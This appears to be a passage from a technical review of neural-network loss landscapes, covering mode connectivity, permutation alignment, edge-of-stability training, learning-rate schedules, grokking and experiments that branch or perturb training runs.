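In 2018, two groups reported that curved low-loss paths join networks from separate training runs. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues fixed the two networks as the ends of a curve with one adjustable bend. They trained the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the curve and moving the bend to lower the loss there. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues used AutoNEB, a method from chemistry. It places a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between the two trained networks and trains each one to lower its loss, moving it only perpendicular to the path. If the loss between two neighbours stays too high, the method inserts another network there.

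They reported low losses. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, quote maximum training losses on CIFAR-10 of 0.022 for the first method and 0.0324 for the second. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on this dataset, and a well-trained one has a loss of about 0.01.

Tian and colleagues dispute both results. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released uses a default seed of 1, so anyone who runs it twice without changing the seed gets two networks with the same initial weights. When Tian and colleagues did this, the two networks' layers had cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98. When they changed the seed for one network, the similarities were close to zero. The method failed to connect this independent pair, and the training loss on its path rose above 1.15. This is a failure on one pair, and it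 doesn't establish which seeds the original experiments used. In four runs of AutoNEB on a 20-layer network with its developers' settings, the highest loss on the path varied from 0.52 to 1.65.

Others have had more success with AutoNEB. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, 2025) used it to connect several pairs of networks trained independently on CIFAR-10 and found no loss barrier. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends. Their network had much wider layers, which may explain the difference.

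Tian and colleagues offer a more reliable method, which moves one network towards the other a few layers at a time:

1. Move the chosen layers a small fraction of the remaining distance towards the other network.
2. Rescale them to restore the original spread of their weights. Averaging unrelated weights makes them too small, as in the toy network above, where the halfway point has weight vectors of length 0.71 and both ends have length 1.
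3. Train until the loss is low again, rescale once more, and repeat.

The procedure usually starts by moving the layers nearest the input, then adds deeper ones in stages. Moving every layer at once worked for a small digit classifier but failed for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. The staged version connected at least ten pairs of networks for each of three main architectures, with training loss below 0.1 along every path. The highest loss for ResNet-18 was about 0.04, and extra tuning on one path lowered that path's highest loss to below 0.006. Tian and colleagues suggest that all solutions found by SGD may belong to one connected low-loss region, but note that no theory yet supports this for such networks.

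Two features of the result limit what it shows about a trained model. First, building the path requires retraining at every step. For ResNet-18 this took the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to train each of the networks it joins, so an ordinary training run would be unlikely to follow such a path by accident. Second, ResNet-18's training loss stayed low along the path, but its test loss, measured on new examples of the same kind, rose. The networks in the middle therefore can't have computed the same function as those at the ends.

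In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found the same pattern in other kinds of model. They adapted the layer-by-layer method to join one pair of independently trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, and one pair of small CLIP models, which match images with captions. The diffusion model's training loss stayed below 0.04 along the whole path, but its test loss reached 0.15 before returning to about 0.04 at the far end.

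They also had 41 networks along the diffusion path each generate 1,000 images from the same random noise. They scored the images with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. The networks in the middle of the path generally scored worse than those at the two ends, though their training loss was about the same. Training had kept that loss low at every step but had not rewarded good images.

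### Do permutations explain the straight-line barriers?

The existence of curved low-loss paths does not explain why the straight line between two runs usually has a barrier. Runs that share their early training and then branch can end with no barrier between them. For independent runs, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so averaging two networks mixes units that do different things. They conjectured that reordering one network's units to match the other's would almost always remove the barrier. This would mean that SGD almost always finds the same basin, up to the order of the units.

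The conjecture is hard to test because a wide layer has far too many orderings to try them all. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, searched for a good ordering with three methods. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units that respond most alike. Weight matching needs no data and pairs the units with the most similar incoming and outgoing weights. The best ordering for one layer depends on the orderings of its neighbours, so weight matching solves one layer at a time and cycles through the network until nothing changes. The third method learns the ordering by trying to lower the loss of the averaged network.

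Git Re-Basin removed the loss barrier between independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 by reordering the units of one network to match those of the other. This worked only when the networks were many times wider than the standard design, and narrower ones kept a barrier. A wide layer may be more likely to contain a close match for each unit. The paper also constructs a pair of networks for which no reordering removes the barrier. The evidence therefore supports the conjecture that reordering can remove the barrier for wide networks on fairly simple tasks, but the conjecture isn't true of all networks.

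### Alignment in transformers

Transformers have other symmetries besides the reordering of units, so reordering alone is not enough to align them. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used a symmetry of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Once the normalisation layers are suitably rewritten, one can rotate this vector and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights without changing the network's function. They aligned pairs of small transformers by rotating the residual stream as well as reordering units and attention heads. The table gives the barriers on test data for an image classifier and for a six-layer GPT-2-style language model trained on books.

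| Alignment before averaging | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reorderings only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

After alignment, the barrier disappeared for the image classifiers, but a barrier of 0.41 nats remained for the language model. At the worst point on the line between the two original language models, the averaged model gives the correct token about 66% of the probability that the originals give it, in geometric mean. Without alignment, it gives the correct token about 1% of that probability.

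The learned method chooses its alignment by lowering the loss of networks near the middle of the line. This is legitimate because a rotation or reordering doesn't change what either endpoint computes. But the result is only the best alignment the search found, so any remaining barrier may be there because the search missed a better one.

Tran and colleagues, whose theorem on attention symmetries appeared in the previous section, also tried to align transformers. They re-initialised part of a trained network, retrained that part from different seeds with the rest frozen, and measured the loss at 25 points between the resulting networks. When they retrained only the first attention layer, alignment removed the barrier on every dataset. When they retrained all the transformer's layers, alignment removed the barrier only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text datasets, a barrier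 remained for every ordering of the heads and every seed they tried.

Failing to find a connection between two networks after alignment doesn't prove that there is none. Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, and there is generally no way to verify that an alignment is the best possible. So nobody has yet shown, even at small scale, that independently trained language models share a basin after alignment, and nobody has proved that they don't.

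### Networks trained with different optimisers

The optimiser can also affect which solutions are connected. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, start from known results about weight decay. If training with AdamW and a weight decay of λ converges, no weight can exceed 1/λ in size. With Muon, the same limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input vector. Each optimiser therefore confines its solutions to its own region.

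For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact solutions within each region form a connected set if the layer is wide enough. The proofs can require enormous widths, which for Muon means four times as many units as there are ways for a unit to be active on some training inputs and inactive on others. For a narrow network, however, the researchers construct a problem on which AdamW and Muon both reach zero loss, but no path of zero loss joins their solutions.

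Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with both optimisers, AdamW and Muon. The straight line between two models had a substantial loss barrier, even when both models came from the same optimiser. Curved low-loss paths connected models from the same optimiser, and also connected AdamW models to Muon models. The pattern of singular values stayed the same along paths between models from one optimiser, but changed gradually from one optimiser's pattern to the other's along paths between AdamW and Muon models. The networks along these cross-optimiser paths therefore differed in their weights, though not much in their loss. Zhang and colleagues report that averaging models across optimisers can improve performance on out-of-distribution data, so at least some behaviour also changes along these paths.

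### Why training stays near an endpoint

If low-loss paths connect separate solutions, one might expect the random jitter of SGD to carry a network along them. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that this seldom happens because the valley gets narrower away from its ends. Their illustration is a particle in a valley whose floor runs in the y direction and whose walls rise in the x direction:

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

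The floor is at x = 0, where V is zero for every y, so nothing pulls the particle along the valley as long as it stays there. But noise of strength T keeps pushing it up the walls, and the average of x² settles at T/g(y). Away from the floor, V rises with g, so the particle feels a force towards places where g is smaller. On average this force is proportional to

−T · g′(y) / g(y)

It pushes the particle towards wider parts of the valley and vanishes when there is no noise. Physicists call such a force entropic.

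The effect can be large when there are many dimensions. If the noise is equal in all directions, the time the particle spends at a given y is proportional to 1/√g(y), and each additional steep direction multiplies this by its own similar factor. (The formula in the paper gives 1/g(y) because it omits a factor of one half, which doesn't affect the argument.) If 100 steep directions all have 10% more curvature in the middle of a path than at its ends, the particle would spend less than 1% as much time in the middle as in an equally long stretch near an end, since 1.1⁻⁵⁰ is about 0.0085.

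Real networks showed the curvature pattern that the argument assumes. On the AutoNEB paths, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the sum of all its eigenvalues both rose towards the middle, even where the loss was nearly constant. Di Carlo and colleagues then started networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, putting them back on the path after each step. The networks moved to the nearest end, in one case even though the loss rose slightly along the way. They moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which increase the noise.

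The experiment was a controlled test of the force along one path. Without the correction after each step, SGD left the path, so the experiment doesn't show where an unconstrained network would end up. It does explain how two runs could remain apart even if no loss barrier separates them. In that case, whatever determined which endpoint a run reached must have acted earlier, at the start or during training.

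### Stability regions in large language models

Large language models are too expensive to retrain many times, so researchers have studied the region around a single model's weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of such models and measured their abilities. Performance hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. Larger models tolerated more noise. Chen and colleagues call the region of steady performance a basin. They describe a broad basin that forms in pretraining and smaller ones inside it that form in later training, for abilities such as mathematics, coding and safety. They argue that fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities if the weights stay inside the basin.

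"Basin" has a different meaning here. It refers to the region around one model in which the model keeps its performance, and the existence of such a region doesn't show what the loss is along the line between two separately trained models.

The evidence is also weaker for fine-tuning than for noise, because random directions are unusually safe. For a small step of length r from a minimum, the loss rises by about r²/2 times the average eigenvalue of the Hessian in a random direction, but by r²/2 times the largest eigenvalue in the worst direction. For example, if a model has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.001 in all the others, the average curvature is about 0.0011, so the loss rises about 90,000 times as much in the worst direction as in a typical random one. Fine-tuning follows a gradient and could easily find such a direction. Chen and colleagues found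 that the landscape is sharp in the worst directions, and that adversarial fine-tuning, which is meant to damage a model, moves close to them and quickly destroys abilities. They prove that a larger basin limits the damage any fine-tuning of a given size can do. However, the guarantee covers only measured abilities, so a model could stay inside the basin and still change its behaviour on inputs that no benchmark includes.

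### Does a barrier mean a different rule?

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether loss barriers between networks correspond to differences in what the networks have learned. They fine-tuned many copies of a pretrained language model on text classification tasks, including deciding whether one sentence implies another. Earlier work suggested that such copies would all be linearly connected, because they start from the same pretrained weights.

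The copies fell into clusters, with little or no barrier on the test data within a cluster and a large one between clusters. Juneja and colleagues tested the models on specially written sentences. A model that only checks which words appear would wrongly classify "the dog chased the cat" as implying "the cat chased the dog". Models in one cluster behaved this way, as if they ignored word order, while those in the other relied on rules of thumb about sentence structure. Reordered units are unlikely to explain the barrier here, because all the copies had inherited the same units in the same order.

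In this case the geometry did correspond to a difference in function, one that the ordinary test score did not show. This is still a correlation in a few tasks. The evidence for which rule each cluster used came from the diagnostic sentences, not the barrier.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, made the connection more precise for image classifiers. They counted two networks as using similar mechanisms if both networks' predictions are unaffected by the same changes to an input. For example, a network that recognises an animal by its shape uses a different mechanism from one that relies on the background, because changing the background should affect only the second network's predictions. They argued that if two networks have a barrier between them even after allowing for symmetries, their mechanisms differ. They also found that a network can keep relying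 on a misleading cue after plain fine-tuning on data without it, and they used the link with connectivity to design a fine-tuning method that removes this reliance more effectively.

A barrier can appear between two networks that differ only by a symmetry, as with networks A and B at the start of this section. They compute the same function, but only a search over orderings of their units reveals that they match. For large transformers, no search is known to find every such match, so a barrier between two of them is only weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. A barrier between two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model is stronger evidence, because their units are likely to be still in the same order.

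The argument also does not hold in reverse, because networks along a path with no training barrier can behave differently. The line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.3, −0.3) has no training barrier, but the network at one end gives both inputs equal weight and the network at the other relies mainly on the first input. The diffusion path and the ResNet-18 path are less artificial examples. Performance on new data worsened along both while the training loss stayed low.

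If held-out loss is low along the whole path, every network on it is close to correct on the kinds of input that are common in the data, so the networks roughly agree on those inputs. The bound from the previous section limits their disagreement tightly on common inputs but very loosely on rare ones. Each network on the path could therefore compute a different function, as long as the differences are on rare inputs.

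A researcher has to run the networks on other data to find out whether they do. Suppose the intended function in the two-input example was x₁ alone, so that the correct output for the input (1, 0) is 1. The loss on that input is then 0.125 at weights (0.5, 0.5), falls to zero at weights (1, 0), and rises to 0.045 at weights (1.3, −0.3). The best network on the line lies between the two that training found, but the training loss can't be used to locate it because that loss is zero everywhere on the line.

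## Measurements taken along the training path

Researchers use barriers to compare networks after training. They can also take measurements during a run to learn how it reached its endpoint and which parts of the landscape it could not have stayed in.

### What researchers can log during a run

Training computes the loss at every step, so recording it takes almost no extra work. From saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, researchers can calculate the distance from the start, ‖θ_t − θ₀‖, and the angle between one step and the next. An angle near 180° means the second step mostly undid the first. Researchers can also record the length and direction of the gradient.

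Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, takes more work. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes about 1.8 billion entries for the digit classifier with 42,200 weights and far too many to store for a language model. But researchers only need its product with a chosen direction v, and two gradients give a good estimate of that:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε

where ε is a small number. Starting from a random v, they multiply by H again and again and rescale each time. The direction with the largest curvature stretches most, so v turns towards it, and the amount of stretching gives the sharpness. A common refinement, the Lanczos algorithm, needs fewer products.

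### The largest curvature a step size allows

Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½λx², with its minimum at x = 0 and a curvature of λ. The slope is λx, so a step of gradient descent gives

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so x jumps to the other side of the minimum at each step but lands closer to it. At a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times as large as at the start. On a quadratic surface with many dimensions, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

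The earlier two-weight network, f(x) = w₂w₁x, has a sharpness of w₁² + w₂² at any solution. This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 4.5 at (2.06, 0.49), where gradient descent from (2, 0.1) ended when the steps were very small. With η = 0.6, the sharpness limit is 3.33, so gradient descent will not settle at (2.06, 0.49). Starting from (2, 0.1), the loss rises from 0.32 to 0.69 and then 1.12, before falling to 0.03. The run ends near (1.08, 0.93), where the sharpness is 2.02. The final function is still f(x) = x, but the larger step size moved the endpoint a long way along the valley.

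### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually reaches the limit during training, although many textbook analyses assume that it stays below. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step. In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with η = 0.01. The sharpness rose to the limit of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The run did not diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at the limit or just above it.

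Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability and the rise that leads to it progressive sharpening. They saw both in convolutional networks, in networks with batch normalisation and in a transformer trained on text. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises.

To check whether the step size was holding the sharpness down, researchers trained a network with a step size that limited the sharpness to 200. At step 6,000 they cut the step size, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped when it reached the new limit.

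The limit on sharpness, which is 2 divided by the step size, can keep a run far from where smaller steps would have taken it. When Cohen and colleagues followed the path of extremely small steps for VGG, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit along that path. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. The limit at that step size is 12.5, so the fast run could not have stayed in the sharpest regions that the slow path crosses.

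### How the swings reduce the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why such runs don't diverge. The valley from the previous section, V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x², illustrates the idea. In that section, the random noise of SGD pushed the network towards the wider parts of the valley. Swings from wall to wall have the same effect, because the slope along the valley is ½g′(y)x² and x² is positive on both sides. The instability keeps the network away from the valley floor, so the effect needs no randomness.

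For a general loss, let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then, approximately,

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x
y_new = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The run goes through a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily.
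2. Once it passes the limit, y is positive, and x changes sign and grows at every step.
3. When x exceeds √(2α/β) in size, the second term in the brackets outweighs the first, and the sharpness falls.
4. When the sharpness drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again.

This effect does not appear in older analyses because they approximate the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is the same everywhere. The correction comes from the cubic term of the Taylor expansion. Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent then behaves much as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes progressive sharpening and at most one unstable direction.

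Training on some simple losses ends with the sharpness below the limit of 2/η. The two-weight run above finished at 2.02, well below its limit of 3.33. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that well-understood problems such as matrix factorisation often leave such a gap. They construct a simple function without one and rigorously explain why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η, as in real networks.

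### Central flows

In practice several directions often reach the limit together, and their swings interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped trying to predict individual swings and derived an equation for the smoothed path, which they call the central flow. With one unstable direction it is

dθ/dt = −η [∇L(θ) + ½σ² ∇S(θ)]

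where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They don't fit σ² to the run. If ordinary descent would push the sharpness past the limit, only one value of σ² holds it at exactly 2/η, and they use that value.

They ran the equation and the real optimiser side by side from the same starting weights. They tested six architectures, including a small transformer, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. In general, the predicted weights stayed close to the real ones and the two networks' outputs matched. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, moved much further from the real run, and its network computed different functions along the way. The step size can therefore affect what the network computes during training as well as how fast it trains.

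In this account, a larger step size makes training move faster through the landscape and shrinks the region in which it can settle. Other settings also influence the route. Fort and Jastrzebski, in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that a higher learning rate, a stronger penalty on large weights and more dropout (randomly switching off units during training) each widened the low-loss region around the path, up to a point.

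A region of limited sharpness can still contain many different functions. In the two-input example, where the inputs always agreed in training, every solution has the same sharpness, so limiting sharpness does not narrow them down.

The central-flow equation is derived informally and covers only full-batch training without momentum (a running average of past steps that many optimisers use). Cohen and colleagues report that it is less accurate with larger step sizes, with ReLU units, and often with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. When training uses small random batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, although large steps and small batches both keep it lower.

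For optimisers that rescale the step for each weight, the quantity to compare with the limit is the curvature after rescaling, with the step size included, rather than the raw sharpness. In Cohen and colleagues' analysis of RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, this quantity hovers around 2, while the raw sharpness can rise or fall.

### Sharpness in language-model pretraining

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, trained on web text with AdamW. The sharpness was very low at the random start, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply during early training, the reverse of progressive sharpening. But the plotted curves are for the raw Hessian, so they don't show whether the rescaled curvature was near its own limit.

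The early peak would explain why developers use warmup, in which the learning rate climbs gradually from a low value. When Zhou and colleagues cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled near the end of warmup, and higher learning rates produced higher spikes. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate from about 0.0005 to 0.004, but it was 1,024 steps at both about 0.004 and about 0.008.

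Later in training, the noise from random batches mattered more. After 20,480 steps, models trained with 7.8 million tokens per batch had reached a lower loss than models trained with 0.49 million, but their loss rose more steeply when the weights were moved in a random direction. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the noise scale, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. To test this, they cut the ratio 16-fold in three ways: lowering the learning rate 16-fold, enlarging the batch 16-fold, and doing both fourfold. The three curves of held-out loss nearly coincided. Lowering the learning rate only fourfold gave a visibly different curve.

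They also derive a formula for how likely training is to be in each of several basins, in which noise favours wide basins over deep ones. The formula assumes infinitely small steps and a run long enough that the starting point no longer matters. Pretraining satisfies neither assumption, so the matching curves are better evidence for the role of noise than the formula is.

### The river valley

Many developers hold the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it near the end. The loss falls slowly while the rate is constant, then drops quickly once it is lowered. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by picturing the landscape as a valley with steep sides and a river that descends gently along its floor. A high learning rate moves the network quickly downriver but keeps it bouncing up the sides, where the loss is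 higher. A lower rate lets it sink to the river.

A loss with two weights shows how large the effect can be:

L(x, y) = 5x² − 0.01y

The curvature across the valley is 10, and the river falls by 0.01 for each unit of y. Suppose random batches add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every slope in the x direction, and each run starts on the river and lasts 10,000 steps.

| Learning rate | Descent along the river | Average extra loss from bouncing | Net fall in loss |
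|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 for the last 100 steps | 0.099 | 0.003 | 0.096 |

In the third run, the loss drops by about 0.047 in the last 100 steps, although the network hardly moves along the river. Nearly all the lasting progress came earlier, but the bouncing hid half of it. On this account, a sudden fall in loss late in pretraining does not necessarily mean that the model has just learned something new, and the losses of two checkpoints saved at different learning rates are hard to compare.

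The central-flow results fit this picture. In those experiments, the loss averaged over the oscillations was the loss on the smoothed path plus a contribution from the oscillations, and Cohen and colleagues could predict both parts. They liken the loss on the smoothed path to the loss after a developer lowers the learning rate. The batch-size experiments also fit, since larger batches, like lower learning rates, reduce the bouncing. These results do not establish that a language model's landscape has only one river, or that separate runs would follow the same one.

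### Is the path low-dimensional?

Some measurements suggest that training uses only a few of the millions of dimensions available to it. If it does, researchers might be able to predict its endpoint, or at least list the possibilities. Huang and Deng describe the typical Hessian of a trained network as having a few large eigenvalues and many others near zero. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the few steepest directions. There are about as many of these directions as classes in the data, so a classifier for the digits 0 to 9 would have about ten.

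But a large gradient need not produce lasting movement. In the river example with a learning rate of 0.1, the slope is typically about 1 across the valley and 0.01 along the river. The steep direction thus accounts for about 99.99% of the squared gradient, even before counting the batch noise, yet all the lasting progress is along the river. Cohen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in networks at the edge of stability, where most of the gradient went into swings that cancelled out over time.

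Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* When they kept only the part of each update that lay in the steepest directions, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part, which was most of each update, training worked about as well as before. Learning therefore happens mostly outside the few directions where the gradient concentrates.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) tried a different restriction in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They chose d random directions before training and let the weights move only along those:

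θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and training adjusts only z, a list of d numbers. For a digit classifier with 199,210 weights, d = 750 was enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training.

Training can succeed in a random 750-dimensional subspace even if ordinary training does not stay in 750 dimensions. Two flat sets in a D-dimensional space usually meet if they extend far enough and their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually do not. A random 750-dimensional subspace should therefore reach good solutions if they form a set with at most 750 fewer dimensions than the whole space. Fort and Jastrzebski used this principle to build a simplified landscape out of large, flat, intersecting low-loss regions. Training in a random subspace of that landscape succeeded once the subspace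 had at least as many dimensions as the regions lacked relative to the whole space.

The experiment is evidence that adequate solutions are plentiful, but it does not help predict which one a run will reach. In a space of 199,210 dimensions, two random 750-dimensional subspaces through the same starting point will almost certainly share no other point, so successful runs in them must end with different weights.

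### Delayed generalisation

The clearest case of a network's function changing while its training loss stays near zero is delayed generalisation, or "grokking", which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking*. In their best-known example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97. The answer to a ÷ b is the number c, from 0 to 96, for which c × b leaves remainder a when divided by 97. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which leaves remainder 1. The network received the numbers only as arbitrary symbols. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations and was tested on the other half.

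| Training steps | Accuracy on the training half | Accuracy on the held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,000 | Close to 100% | Little better than guessing (about 1%) |
| 100,000 | Close to 100% | Only beginning to rise |
| Nearly 1,000,000 | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

For about 99,000 steps, neither accuracy gave any sign that the network was changing. A developer who stopped training then would have had a network that had memorised its equations, but continuing on the same data produced one that could divide. Researchers later examined networks trained on similar tasks and found that an algorithm for the arithmetic had been forming before the held-out accuracy rose.

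The held-out equations revealed the change in this experiment because they were of the same kind as the training equations, and the rule covered both. The experiment also repeated its data unusually often, making many thousands of passes through a tiny dataset. Language models never reach a training loss near zero in pretraining, so their overall loss would not show the same pattern, though a similar change on a rare kind of input could go unnoticed in the average.

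Weight decay is one likely cause of such late changes. Power and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the amount of data the network needed to generalise. The earlier two-input network, a·x₁ + b·x₂, shows how weight decay can change a function after the loss has stopped falling. Training starts again from (1, −0.6), with a step size of 0.1, and each step also removes a ten-thousandth of each weight.

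| Step | Training loss | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.0000001 | 1.30 |
| 4,700 | 0.0000001 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.79 |
| 50,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.51 |

After step 50 the training loss is constant, but weight decay keeps shrinking the difference between a and b. If the intended function was the average of the two inputs, the network improves throughout. If it was x₁ alone, the network matches it at step 4,700 and then gets steadily worse.

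## Experiments that change the starting point

In the toy networks, the starting weights determine the endpoint exactly, at least until weight decay gradually removes their influence. Nobody can calculate the endpoint this way for a large network, but researchers can change the start and observe what changes at the end. They have copied networks partway through training, altered single weights, rescaled all the initial weights, and trained one network to imitate another that started from the same weights.

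### Branching a run partway through

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) investigated when the outcome of a training run becomes settled. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and image alterations. They measured the error rate at 30 points on the straight line between the two finished networks. If the error rate stayed less than two percentage points above the average of the two ends, they called the network stable at step k.

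When k is zero, the copies share their initial weights and differ only in the randomness of SGD. A small digit classifier was stable even then. For the larger networks, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, so the initial weights alone did not determine which basin a run reached. The larger networks all became stable later in training.

| Network | Data | Stable from |
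|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% of training |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% of training |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% of training |

Copies made later also have fewer steps left in which to separate, which could have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after making the copies and trained every copy for the full number of steps. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the pattern depended on the network's state when it was copied rather than on the number of steps left.

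The ImageNet figures are for error measured on test images. When error was measured on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point tested.

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the full network's accuracy if trained alone. To look for one, researchers train the whole network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and train again. With 3.5% of its weights, LeNet reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the full network. When the same connections started from new random values, accuracy was 97.5%, so the original values helped a little.

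In ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with standard settings, the pruned networks fell about three points short of the full networks. Frankle and colleagues found that pruned networks matched the full one only if they were stable in the branching experiment. For larger networks, this required resetting the remaining weights to their values from early in training rather than step zero.

### Changing a single weight

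In the branching experiment, the two copies receive different noise at every remaining step, so the result doesn't show how large a disturbance has to be. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise:

1. Train a network to step t.
2. Make two copies and add a small random change to the weights of one.
3. Finish training both with the same batches in the same order and the same alterations to the images, so that nothing else differs.
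4. Measure the loss barrier between the results.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x shows how such a small change can matter. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 + η(1 − w₁w₂), which is positive for any reasonable step size, so the sum never changes sign. A run from (0.1, −0.099), where the sum is 0.001, ends near (1, 1), while a run from (0.1, −0.101), where the sum is −0.001, ends near (−1, −1). The loss halfway between these endpoints is 0.5. With η = 0.1, the first run's sum grows to about 0.045 after 40 steps, which is too large for lowering w₂ by 0.002 to change where the run ends.

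Sensitivity also fell quickly in the real network. The same changes made only 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. The direction of the change mattered little at the start, but later, changes along the gradient of a random batch had a larger effect than changes in random directions.

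The comparison with the toy network has limits. The gap between the two toy runs grows exponentially near the saddle point, but in ResNet-20 neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. The two toy endpoints also compute the same function, since they differ only by a change of sign in both weights. If the barriers in ResNet-20 came from a similar symmetry, the disturbance would have made no practical difference.

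Kwok and colleagues tested whether the barriers arose because training had merely shuffled the units of one copy without changing what it computes. They reordered the units to match the other copy as well as they could, and the barriers did not shrink at all. The copies had begun with the same units in the same order, so a good match should have been easy to find if shuffling were the cause. The copies' internal activations also differed more when the barrier was higher. Averaging the two copies' outputs gave better accuracy when their activations differed more, which suggests that they were making different mistakes. A better alignment method might still lower the barriers, but it is more likely that the copies compute different functions.

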